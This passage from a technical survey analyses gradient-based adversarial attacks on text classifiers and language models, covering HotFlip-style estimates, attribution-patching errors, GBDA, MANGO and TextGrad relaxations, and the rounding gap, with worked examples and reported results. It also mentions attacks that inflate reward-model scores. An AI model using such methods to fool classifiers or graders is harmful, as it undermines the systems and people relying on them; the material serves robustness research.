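where H is the table of second derivatives at the current word. The first-order estimate keeps only g·δ. Going twice as far in the same direction doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term. The remainder R can grow even faster. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound it by a constant times the cube of the distance.

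Suppose the embedding is a single number e, the loss is e − e², and the current word is at e = 0. The slope there is 1, so the estimated change in loss from switching to a word at e is e. The second-order term is −e², and there are no higher-order terms.

| New word at | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 |

An attacker who trusted the estimates would choose the word at 2, which is the worst of the four. This error is systematic. In any given direction, the estimate is proportional to distance, so distant words tend to get the most extreme scores. The top-ranked words therefore tend to be the ones with the least reliable estimates.

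### Why small noise does not help

Averaging gradients over small noise fixes a different problem, which is small ripples in the loss. With a ripple added, the loss in the example becomes e − e² + 0.03 sin(100e). The slope at zero is now 4, so the estimate for the word at 0.1 is 0.4, although the true change is only 0.07. Noise with a width of 0.05 removes almost all of the ripple from the average slope and brings that estimate back to 0.1. For the word at 2, the same noise lowers the estimate from 8 to 2, but the true change is still about −2.

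Without the ripple, the loss is a simple upside-down bowl. Symmetric noise doesn't change the average slope of a bowl, so even very wide noise would leave it at 1.

To predict the effect of moving to the word at 2, the attacker would have to average the slope along the way there:

$$L(e+\delta) - L(e) = \int_0^1 \nabla L(e+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt.$$

For e − e², the slopes between 0 and 2 average −1. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives −2, the exact change. But each replacement lies at the end of a different path, so it needs its own set of gradients. Running the model on the new text takes less computation and gives the exact loss.

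*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) improved its choice of replacements by averaging the first-order estimate over random token replacements, which are full-sized changes to the text.

### Errors inside language models

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models use the same estimate, and they have measured its errors in more detail. They want to know how much one component of the model, such as an attention head, contributes to an output. Activation patching measures this directly: they run the model on two inputs that differ by a word or a name, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change as the gradient times the difference between the two activations.

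Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the estimate's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. The estimated ranking was still far better than chance, with a correlation to the true ranking of between 0.35 and 0.72 (0 would mean no relation). But individual components could be badly misranked. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but was ranked only 27th, because its effect was underestimated by a factor of 4.4.

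They traced most of the error to the part of the network after the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that caused the error. Gradients may therefore predict the effect of word substitution poorly, since nearly the whole model comes after a word's embedding.

Adding the second-order term often reduces the error, in the best case from 7.4% to 0.6%. In the worst case, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large even for a second-order formula. In one GPT-2 task, averaging ten gradients along the path cut the error from 18.1% to 3.3%.

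On a test of factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the same averaging only reduced the error from 51.7% to 40.6%. Zhang and Wang's method, which applies the second-order correction in five short steps, reduced it to 40.7%. Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so it is odd that they leave nearly the same large error. Ordinary curvature doesn't seem to fully explain this. The loss may change abruptly in a region that neither method samples, or there may be a mismatch between the gradients and the measured effects.

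The estimate can also work well in one model and fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two robot-control models that take written instructions. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. It would therefore help an attacker to check a few estimates against the true loss before relying on the rest.

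### Ranking the whole vocabulary

*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) ranked every possible token at a position by its true loss and compared that ranking with the gradient's. On four language models, the agreement was 0.503 to 0.517 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a random order scores about 0.50. The paper cites agreement of over 0.90 for images.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the gradient is useless for choosing words, because the score is blunt. The score, called rank-biased overlap, takes the top d entries of both lists, finds the share they have in common, and averages this share over all depths d. The average can give extra weight to small depths. But two random orders of 32,000 tokens have almost nothing in common near the top, so they would score close to 0 if small depths had much extra weight. A random score of 0.50 implies that every depth counted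 about equally.

With equal weights, a gradient that put the ten best tokens first, in the right order, and shuffled the other 31,990 would score only 0.502. Such a gradient would still be very useful to an attacker, who needs only a few good replacements. The measurement therefore shows that the gradient ranks the vocabulary as a whole poorly, but not whether it finds the best few tokens.

The sample was also small, with 20 prompts and four positions in each. A word-substitution attack only has to rank the words in a candidate set, whose embeddings are often closer to the original word's, so the estimates should be more accurate. But the true effects of those words may also be more alike, in which case small errors could change the ranking.

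Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, search for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, which helps to show what the feature represents. For 50 features, they drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by the gradient and recorded which ones increased the activation. These improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, but the largest were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens from the entire vocabulary instead, the better ranks contained more of the improvements.

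So the gradient carries information about single tokens, but it is very noisy, and some of its errors are systematic. When Cardoso and colleagues took replacements from the language model's predictions, many of the successful ones were near the very bottom of the gradient's ranking. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

### Using the gradient as a filter

A noisy ranking is still useful if the attacker checks the top candidates. *CamoDocs* keeps the tokens with the highest estimates, removes those that make the text incoherent, and computes the exact loss only for the rest. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlitchMiner* that HotFlip tests only the top-ranked candidate at each step. Later methods test many candidates per step.

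But the attack's success could come mostly from the exact measurements. Suppose an attacker ignores the gradient, picks 512 of the 140,000 replacements at random, and measures the effect of each. The best of them will, on average, rank about 273rd overall, in the top 0.2%. A gradient shortlist is worth computing only if it leads to a better replacement than this.

A gradient shortlist doesn't always do much better than random replacements. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, compared the two when trying to reconstruct the text from which a model had generated an image. Both searches measured 512 candidates at each step. The gradient shortlist did better on the score that both were maximising, but the recovered texts were about equally close to the originals, as were the images made from them. Both searches also made most of their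 progress in the first 25 steps. Williams and colleagues ask why the gradient makes so little difference, and the arithmetic above is probably part of the answer.

In another recovery problem, the gradient makes the search much faster. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reconstructs a text from the internal states the text produces in a language model. The method works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 20-token texts perfectly whether it tried tokens in random order or in an order guided by gradients, but the random order took 3,890 seconds on average and the guided order took 28. In larger models, the guided search tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 270 of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

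*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also separates the two jobs. It takes many gradient steps through embedding space before picking a token and checking it. It computes a new gradient at every step, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from a single point.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, recovering up to ten random tokens from a small model's next-token probabilities. A gradient shortlist with exact checks recovered only 11.8% of the texts. A search through mixtures of tokens recovered 79.5%, so the probabilities contained enough information and the shortlist failed to use it. They note that recovery from internal states is easier because it can proceed one token at a time. When all ten tokens are unknown, the gradient at each position depends on nine others that are mostly wrong, so a replacement that looks good in that text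 may be useless in the correct one.

Another remedy is to trust the gradient only for nearby tokens, since Wu and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to distance. Their method looks for glitch tokens, which a language model cannot reliably repeat. From a starting token, it estimates how uncertain the model would be about each of the 32 nearest tokens, measures the eight most promising exactly, and continues from the best of those. Over ten models, it found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses, about 10% more than the best earlier method. The earlier methods looked for unusual patterns in the embeddings or grouped similar tokens together, so the comparison shows that the search works, but not how much of its success comes from considering only nearby tokens. Even the nearest tokens can be far away, as Asghar and colleagues found for GloVe.

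Attacks on classifiers often use the gradient to choose which word to change, which is easier than predicting the effect of a particular change. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a gradient attack on a classifier of tweets, ranks the words by importance and then runs the classifier on each synonym in turn. If no synonym changes the classifier's answer, the attack keeps the one that lowers its confidence most and moves to the next word. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a detector of malicious web requests against five word-level attacks, and the detector was least robust to the only one that ranks words by gradient. The attacks also differ in how they choose replacements, so the ranking may not be the reason.

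With 15 substitutes for each of 20 words, there are only 300 single-word changes, few enough to test each one exactly. The gradient saves the most computation when any word in the vocabulary can be a substitute, but its estimates then also have to cover the longest distances between word embeddings.

Exact measurements might also improve the estimates that an attacker doesn't check. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components have the same sign on a single input. They measured a small sample exactly and added its median error to all the remaining estimates. For Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

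That correction would do little to help choose words, because adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate leaves their order unchanged. A correction specific to each token could change the order. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across inputs. By learning these errors in advance, they cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task. The low estimates for punctuation in Cardoso and colleagues' experiment suggest that some tokens have recurring errors too. If so, an attacker could learn those errors from earlier texts and adjust the ranking before choosing which words to test.

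## Can the choice of words be made continuous?

A first-order estimate uses the gradient at the original word to predict the effect of replacing it completely. A relaxation instead lets the attacker replace the word gradually, moving through mixtures of words and recomputing the gradient after each small step. These attacks are very effective against text classifiers, but they produce mixtures, which the attacker still has to turn into words.

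### Mixtures of words

Each position in the text gets a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The model then receives the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e(j),$$

where π_ij is the probability of token j at position i. In the earlier example, "pleasing" had the embedding (0.6, 0.2) and "satisfying" had (0.9, 0.1). A mixture of 70% "pleasing" and 30% "satisfying" has the embedding (0.69, 0.17). No word lies there, but the network can compute a loss. When one token has all the probability, the mixture is simply that token's embedding, so the relaxed loss equals the true loss at every real text.

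The probabilities must stay positive and add up to 1. Most attacks ensure this by giving each token an unrestricted score and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The attacker then follows the gradient with respect to the scores.

The softmax causes trouble near real words, where one token has a probability p close to 1. The slope of p with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), which is then almost zero. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, had this problem with FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment. They gave each original token a score of 20 and the other 30,521 tokens a score of 0, so the original had 99.994% of the probability. The slopes were too small for one of their tests, so they lowered the score to 10. That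 makes p(1 − p) nearly 4,000 times larger but leaves the original token with only 42% of the probability, so the search no longer starts close to the original sentence.

That test compared a straight-line prediction with the actual change in FinBERT's output. The two agreed only for input changes much smaller than a typical paraphrase. For larger input changes, the output change levelled off because a mixture of token embeddings cannot leave the region between them. An attack that computes a new gradient after every small step does not rely on a single prediction over a large change.

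### The rounding gap

Suppose an attacker may use two words at one position, with embeddings 0 and 1, and p is the share of the second word. Suppose also that the correct label leads by

$$4(p-0.5)^2 - 0.5 .$$

The classifier is right with either word alone, where the lead is +0.5, but wrong with an even mixture, where the lead is −0.5. The attack finds this mixture, at p = 0.5, but rounding to either word restores the correct answer, and this loss in attack quality is called the rounding gap.

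The gap arises because the lead curves between the two words. If it followed a straight line, the mixture's lead would be a weighted average of the two words' leads, and at least one of the words would do as well as the mixture. If the lead were linear in each position's probabilities, the attacker could round a whole text to actual words, one position at a time, and lose nothing. The average loss of actual texts drawn at random with those probabilities is linear in this way.

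### GBDA: a distribution of texts

GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack of Guo and colleagues, is designed to lower that average. It keeps a matrix Θ of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token. The softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row gives a text.

The draw itself gets in the way of the gradient. A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the drawn token as it was and occasionally switches it to another, so the loss of a drawn text is flat with jumps. GBDA therefore feeds the model a Gumbel-softmax sample:

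$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)} .$$

Each g is random noise, computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the attacker added this noise to the scores and picked the token with the highest total, the chance of picking each token would equal its softmax probability. GBDA applies a softmax to the totals instead, so the sample is a mixture that changes smoothly with Θ.

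The temperature T controls how mixed the sample is. For example, two words with scores 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the noise values are 0.3 and 0.9, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9. At T = 1, the sample is 60% the first word and 40% the second. At T = 0.1, it is 98% the first word and 2% the second.

Temperature works much like a smoothing width. At T = 1, about 73% of samples for these two words are real mixtures, in which neither word has more than 90% of the weight. This falls to 9% at T = 0.1 and 0.9% at T = 0.01. At low temperatures, the few mixtures have very steep slopes and the other samples have almost none, which causes the same trouble that the steep ramp caused for averaged gradients. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but the loss is then measured on mixtures of words rather than on actual text.

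In the rounding example, with equal scores for the two words, the average lead of the correct label is:

| Input to the model | Average lead |
|---|---|
| Even mixture, no noise | −0.50 |
| Gumbel-softmax samples, T = 1 | −0.17 |
| Gumbel-softmax samples, T = 0.1 | +0.40 |
| Actual words | +0.50 |

At T = 1 the attack would seem to succeed on average, although both words fail. Lowering the temperature removes most of this error.

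### What GBDA minimises

GBDA's loss has three terms. The main one is the margin loss, max(lead + κ, 0), where the lead is the correct label's raw score minus the highest raw score among the wrong labels. Guo and colleagues tried values of 3, 5 and 10 for κ. If κ is 5, the loss reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by at least 5. This margin gives some protection against rounding, since the actual words can do somewhat worse than the mixtures and still fool the classifier.

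The fluency term uses a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. The term is low when the mixtures put their probability on tokens that are likely under the language model. The language model and the classifier under attack must share a vocabulary, so for BERT the researchers had to train a suitable language model themselves. Hou and colleagues later left GBDA out of their tests on two other classifiers because its official code included no matching language model.

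The similarity term uses BERTScore, which represents each token by a vector that depends on its context. It pairs every token in the original text with the most similar token in the new text and averages the similarities, giving rare tokens more weight.

The search starts near the original text, with a score of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for every other token. With BERT's 30,522 tokens, a score of 15 gives the original token 99% of the probability. A score of 12 gives it 84%, so a 40-token text drawn at the start would contain about six random tokens. GBDA then takes 100 steps with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each score, and averages ten samples at every step. A 40-token text has about 1.2 million scores, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is excessive, since most successful examples change only a few tokens.

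At the end, GBDA draws up to 100 actual texts and stops when one fools the classifier. This makes the rounding gap much less harmful, because even if only 3% of the drawn texts worked, 100 draws would find one 95% of the time.

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per task. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews. A GPT-2 classifier's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 6.6% on AG News. The attack took about 20 seconds per text.

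Another small gap arises when an attack works with pieces of words, because the classifier may split the resulting text differently. An attack may produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the classifier receives the word "juicy" and may split it into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies already account for it.

### Transfer by sampling

A distribution also gives the attacker many texts to try on another model. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ against a GPT-2 classifier, then drew up to 1,000 texts and sent them to BERT until BERT misclassified one. On AG News this cut BERT's accuracy to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries. The attack needed only the labels from BERT. Texts drawn from the same distributions cut the accuracy of two other classifiers, ALBERT and RoBERTa, to 7.5% and 10.7%.

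These figures are not comparable with transfer rates for images, where each altered image usually gets one attempt. The texts also differed more from the originals, with an average similarity score of 0.69, compared with 0.90 in the direct attack on GPT-2. The researchers found that a lower weight on similarity produced more aggressive changes that transferred better.

### MANGO: one token at a time

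If an attack rounds every position at once, the rounding errors add up. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) introduces MANGO, an attack that rounds one position and then lets the others adjust. It uses the same three-part loss as GBDA but doesn't add Gumbel noise to the mixtures.

In the earlier example, two words fail separately but succeed as a mixture. If the text has a second position where a replacement would lower the correct label's lead by 0.6, the search leaves that position unchanged while the mixture fools the model, because the replacement would make the text less similar to the original. When MANGO fixes the first position to a real word, the lead jumps to +0.5 and the margin loss becomes positive. The search therefore makes the second replacement, and the lead falls to −0.1. An attack that rounded everything at once would have stopped at +0.5 and failed.

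Each round of MANGO has four steps:

1. Optimise the mixtures with Adam, for 100 steps in the first round and half as many in each later one.
2. Pick the position with the highest entropy, which means the one whose probability is spread most evenly.
3. Shortlist up to five tokens for that position, using their probabilities and the direction of the gradient.
4. Compute the loss for each shortlisted token and fix the best one.

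MANGO starts with the positions whose mixtures are most evenly spread, because rounding these is likely to do the most damage, and the damage is easiest to repair while most other positions are still free. In a test on ten film reviews, this order led to a lower final loss than starting with the positions that were nearly decided. The number of steps halves with each position rounded and falls below one after seven positions, so nearly all the repair happens early.

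Gaiński and Bałazy tested the attacks on BERT with 1,000 training texts per task. They chose training texts because a model is harder to fool on examples it has learned from. The last two tasks ask whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | No attack | Rounding all at once | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6 | 43.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
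| IMDB | 98.2 | 30.5 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Yelp | 99.9 | 35.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| MNLI, changing the premise | 94.7 | 31.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| MNLI, changing the hypothesis | 94.7 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The "all at once" attack is MANGO with a single rounding at the end. Plots of the loss for nine film reviews explain its poor results. Its loss was the lowest of the three attacks before rounding, but then rose sharply. GBDA's loss was higher before rounding but rose much less. MANGO's loss jumped each time it fixed a token, then fell again, and ended lowest.

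On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, MANGO did four points worse than GBDA. With 1,000 texts, that difference is unlikely to be chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Text length is probably not the reason, since MANGO did very well on the long IMDB reviews. The difference in the last row is only three texts and could easily be luck.

The comparison with GBDA may be somewhat unfair. GBDA left BERT with 12.9% accuracy on AG News in this comparison, but 2.5% in its own paper. The training texts could explain some of the gap. Gaiński and Bałazy also appear to have started all the gradient attacks with a score of 10 for each original token, which gives it only a 42% probability. More than half the tokens in a text drawn at the start of GBDA would then be random.

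It's also unclear how much of MANGO's advantage comes from readjusting the other positions. On AG News it used 496 queries per text, while the version that rounds all positions at once used 102. Some of the extra queries measured the exact loss of real candidates, which helps even without readjustment. A version that fixed tokens one by one without readjusting the rest would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't test one.

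### Gaussian smoothing on the word scores

Gaiński and Bałazy also built a version of MANGO that needs no gradients. It adds Gaussian noise to the word scores and estimates the slope of the smoothed loss with the two-point formula, using these scores in place of pixel values. So Gaussian smoothing can work on text if the noise is added to the scores and the model accepts mixtures. They call their setting "gray-box" because an ordinary text interface doesn't accept mixtures.

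The attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 9.7%, but it needed 3,728 queries, and the average similarity to the original fell to 0.57, compared with 0.78 for ordinary MANGO. The likely cause is that there are around a million scores, and a few thousand loss values give little information about their slopes. With a smoothing width of 0.1, the noise typically changes the odds between two words by about 15%, so it mostly serves to estimate the missing gradient and does little to smooth a rough loss.

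### TextGrad: where and what to change

TextGrad, the attack of Hou and colleagues, has a fixed limit on the number of words it can change, unlike GBDA and MANGO. It has to decide which positions to change as well as which words to put there. These decisions depend on each other, because a position is only worth changing if there is a good substitute for the word there.

TextGrad gives each position i a number z_i, which is 1 if the attack changes that position and 0 if not. Each candidate word j at that position has a number u_ij, which is 1 for the chosen word and 0 for the others. The relaxation lets all these numbers lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The u values at each position must add up to 1, and all the z values together to at most k, the permitted number of changes.

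At each step, TextGrad treats the numbers as probabilities and draws 20 actual texts. It computes the gradient at each text as if the zeros and ones could vary continuously, averages the 20 gradients, takes a PGD step and returns to the permitted region. For example, if k is 2 and the z values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, they add up to 2.3, so TextGrad subtracts 0.1 from each to get 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5.

The model therefore only ever processes real words, and the loss itself has no rounding gap. The gradients are still local slopes that have to stand for whole replacements. Suppose the choices act on the embeddings in the usual way, so that the embedding at position i is

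$$(1-z_i)\,e(x_i) + z_i\sum_j u_{ij}\,e(s_{ij}),$$

where x_i is the original word and s_ij a candidate. The slope for z_i is then the gradient at that position multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings, which is HotFlip's first-order estimate. HotFlip takes the gradient only at the current word. TextGrad takes it at the original word in some samples and at the substitute in others.

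This can correct a large error. In the earlier example with the loss e − e², the first-order estimate for the word at 2 was +2, although the true change was −2. The slope is 1 at the original word and −3 at the new one. If half the samples contain the new word, the average slope is −1, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the true change. The correction is exact only for a quadratic loss and an even split, but small noise around the current word can't provide such a correction.

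Hou and colleagues let most attacks change up to a quarter of the words. On short film-review sentences, TextGrad fooled BERT 93.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a greedy search over candidates produced in the same way and 85.7% for GBDA, which took about three times as long as TextGrad. Across five datasets and three ordinary classifiers, TextGrad had the highest success rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also led in 10 of 12 comparisons on classifiers trained to resist attacks, though Hou and colleagues write that it led in all 12. GBDA led in the other two, with texts that were far less natural as measured by a language model.

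Sampling raises TextGrad's success rate considerably. TextGrad can restart from a new random point if it fails. Without restarts, its success rate was 90.3% on the film-review sentences, and removing the sampling as well reduced this to 78.3%. On AG News, the same change reduced the rate from 68.9% to 54.2%. This is good evidence that averaging over random word choices helps a gradient attack on text, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from using real words or from computing more gradients.

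The results also suggest that mixtures and displaced embeddings can represent real word changes poorly. Four defences trained BERT on altered embeddings, and the resulting models were only 6.5% to 10.2% accurate under TextGrad's attack. Training on TextGrad's own examples gave 50.6% accuracy under the same attack, but reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.1% to 80.4%. This defence had the advantage of training against the attack used in the test, but it also did better than the other four against three query-only attacks.

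### Words outside the synonym lists

GBDA and MANGO can choose any token in the vocabulary. They only penalize losses of fluency and similarity, so a large enough gain in the margin can outweigh the penalties. Gaiński and Bałazy see the unrestricted choice of tokens as an advantage, because a fixed list may rule out a word that would fit the new context. But it also makes the success rates of GBDA and MANGO not directly comparable with those of attacks limited to synonyms.

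Some of the published examples change the meaning so much that the classifier's new prediction is arguably right. In one MANGO example, the premise describes houses full of embroidery, and the hypothesis is that there is none. MANGO changed the hypothesis to "there is no erosion in the ruins". The model then classified the new hypothesis as neither supported nor contradicted by the premise, which is correct. In another, MANGO turned a news item about bankruptcy laws into one about "elections laws", and the predicted topic changed from business to world news. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide limits, which removes the contradiction the model had correctly detected.

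TextGrad filters antonyms and the most common function words out of its candidates. Even so, when four people judged 100 film-review sentences from its successful attacks, their answers matched the original label only 43.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. So the 93.5% success rate measures how often TextGrad changes BERT's answer, and BERT must be clearly wrong on a far smaller share of sentences. The query-only attack with the best text quality did slightly worse, at 39.75%, so the problem isn't specific to relaxations.

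### Recent attempts to close the gap

One way to avoid useless mixtures is to penalise them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) searches for tokens that inflate the scores of models that grade reasoning, and adds an entropy penalty that grows during the search. In the two-word example, the even mixture stays a local minimum until the penalty's weight, λ, passes 2, after which the search moves to one of the words. Both words still fail, because a penalty can make the search settle on real tokens but can't make those tokens work. In the paper's tests, the method raised one model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but another's fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

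Smoothing may make a mixture or embedding tolerate noise without making it tolerate rounding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, added Gaussian noise while optimising an embedding for a language model. The search still converged with noise ten times as wide as the spread of the model's own embedding values, but rounding to the nearest token undid the effect at every noise level they tried. A likely reason is that random noise mostly moves an embedding in directions that hardly affect the model's output, whereas rounding removes the change that the search made.

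Other methods check real tokens during the search. Skapars and colleagues' mixture search, which recovers hidden texts from a model's output probabilities, rounds its mixtures to real tokens at every step and stops if the resulting text reproduces the output. The mixtures therefore only need to round to the right text at one step, even if they never converge to single tokens. On the smallest model, the search recovered every three-token text and 86.7% of seven-token texts, but only 13.6% of ten-token texts.

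Checking real tokens early can also save a lot of time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* compares two ways of recovering a text from a model's internal states, one token at a time. The method that tried a real token at every step recovered every text and took 0.65 seconds per token. The paper's own method rounds only once per token, and its most accurate version took 30.6 seconds on the same texts. In a separate test, that version recovered 97.5% of texts, compared with 66.9% for the standard version. The paper attributes the improvement to a wider choice of tokens when rounding, but the more accurate version also took twice as many steps. With the narrower choice, the same number of steps recovered about 84%, so both changes probably helped.

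*Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) raises a different objection to GBDA, which is that GBDA lowers the average loss over a distribution of texts, while the user needs only one good text. In principle, both goals lead to the same text, because the average loss is lowest when all the probability is on the best text. But the search may never reach that point, and a step that lowers the relaxed loss can sharply raise the loss of the actual text.

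Wang and colleagues tested this on a related problem, finding a short instruction that makes a language model classify texts correctly. On GPT-2 Large, Gumbel-softmax did worse than a gradient shortlist with exact checks on all six datasets, with 56.2% accuracy against 75.9% on AG News. On OPT-350M, Gumbel-softmax did better on two of the six. Their own method keeps the continuous scores but accepts a change only if it improves the actual text. When they removed that condition, accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 88.0% to 75.3%. Their method beat the gradient shortlist, which keeps no scores from one step to the next, in 8 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than two points.

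## Can the loss be averaged over random word changes instead?

Mixtures of words cause a rounding gap because no text corresponds to them. An attacker can avoid mixtures by changing words at random, running the model on each new text and averaging the losses. This average is smooth, and some actual text always achieves its best value. But estimating its slopes can take many runs of the model, and there is little evidence that the averaging itself makes attacks on text classifiers stronger.

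### An average over actual texts

Each position i again has a list of probabilities, where π_ij belongs to word j. The attacker draws one word at each position, independently of the others, and gets an actual text z. The average loss is

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(z)] = \sum_{z} L(z)\prod_i \pi_{i,z_i}.$$

Averaging the loss over random word changes is the discrete counterpart of the smoothed loss. The word probabilities control the amount of smoothing, as the smoothing width does in the continuous case. If the original words have nearly all the probability, most draws are the original text.

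Every term in the sum contains exactly one probability from each position, so F is linear in any one position's probabilities when the others are fixed. *Submodular Functions* (2009), a survey, calls F the multilinear extension when there are two options per position, and *Local Distribution and the Symmetry Gap* (2015) uses the version with many options per position.

Because of this linearity, the slope for word j at position i is the average loss of the texts that have word j there. The difference between two words' slopes is the average change in loss from replacing one with the other while the rest of the text varies.

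Linearity also lets the attacker turn the probabilities into a text whose loss is at least F. At the first position, the current average is a weighted average of the values it would take with each word fixed there. At least one word must give a value no lower than the current average, so the attacker fixes that word and repeats the step at each remaining position. The highest possible F is therefore the highest loss of any permitted text, and there is no rounding gap.

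Mixed embeddings offer no such guarantee, because the loss of a mixture depends on what the network does with embeddings that no text produces.

Guo and colleagues call this average non-differentiable and replace it with mixtures in GBDA. Strictly speaking, it has a gradient everywhere because it is a polynomial in the probabilities.

### Two words that only work together

Suppose the attacker can keep or swap each of two words, and wants to raise the loss:

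| Words swapped | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| First only | 0.8 |
| Second only | 0.9 |
| Both | 3 |

Greedy search tries each swap alone, finds that both lower the loss, and stops at 1. Now let the attacker swap the first word with probability p and the second with probability q. The average loss is

$$F = 1 - 0.2p - 0.1q + 2.3pq,$$

so its slopes are −0.2 + 2.3q for p and −0.1 + 2.3p for q. If both probabilities are one half, the slopes are +0.95 and +1.05. Following them uphill raises both probabilities to 1, which gives the double swap and a loss of 3.

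The result depends on where the search starts. At p = q = 0.02, the slopes are −0.15 and −0.05, and the search returns to the original text. At p = q = 0, they are −0.2 and −0.1, exactly the effects of the single swaps that greedy search measures. The original text is therefore still a local maximum of F, even after averaging. The same is true of any text that every single swap makes worse, so the attacker has to start far enough away from such a text.

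Starting each swap at a probability of 0.5 is not always enough for the search to find a combination that raises the loss. Suppose each of ten swaps lowers the loss by 0.1, but making all ten together adds an extra 5. At a probability of 0.5, a draw includes all nine of the other swaps only once in 512 times on average. The slope of the average loss with respect to each swap's probability is then −0.1 + 5/512, or about −0.09, so the search lowers the probabilities when it should raise them. It would need to start with probabilities above 0.65.

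Extra substitutes also weaken the signal. If each word in the two-word example had 14 more substitutes with no effect, and all 16 options were equally likely, the useful partner would appear in only one draw in 16. The average effect of the first swap would then be −0.2 + 2.3/16, or about −0.06, so even in this small example the average would no longer point clearly towards the double swap.

### Limits on the number of changes

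Attacks usually limit how many words may change, and the rounding gap can return if the limit applies only on average. Suppose the attacker may swap at most one of the two words, and tries to enforce this by requiring p + q ≤ 1. The best value of F is then 1.43, at p = 0.48 and q = 0.52, but the best permitted text is the original, with a loss of 1. About a quarter of the draws break the limit by swapping both words, and the whole gain comes from those draws.

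This can't happen if returns diminish, so that each swap gains less when other swaps are already in place. *Submodular Functions* shows that F then curves upwards as probability shifts from one swap to another, so one end of the shift is at least as good as the middle. The two-word example has increasing returns instead.

The attacker could also discard draws that break the limit. The average would then never exceed the highest loss of any permitted text, but it would no longer be linear in each position's probabilities.

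### Estimating the slopes from losses

A 20-word text can have far too many versions to add up, so the attacker has to sample. The score-function estimate uses the identity

$$\nabla F = \mathbb{E}\,[L(z)\,\nabla \log P(z)],$$

where P(z) is the probability of drawing the text z. It needs the loss of each drawn text but no gradient of the model. The value-based formula for Gaussian smoothing is a special case, because there the gradient of the log probability is η/σ². *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimate works for both discrete and continuous variables and is correct on average, but can have high variance.

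In the two-word example at even odds, the gradient of log P with respect to p is +2 if the draw swaps the first word and −2 if it doesn't. The four texts are equally likely, and they contribute these amounts to the slope for p:

| Words swapped | Loss | Contribution | Contribution after subtracting 1.425 from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | −2 | +0.85 |
| First only | 0.8 | +1.6 | −1.25 |
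| Second only | 0.9 | −1.8 | +1.05 |
| Both | 3 | +6 | +3.15 |
| Average | 1.425 | +0.95 | +0.95 |

Both columns of contributions average to the true slope, but subtracting the mean loss cuts the standard deviation from 3.2 to 1.6. The attacker then needs about 11 draws instead of 47 to get the slope's sign right 98% of the time.

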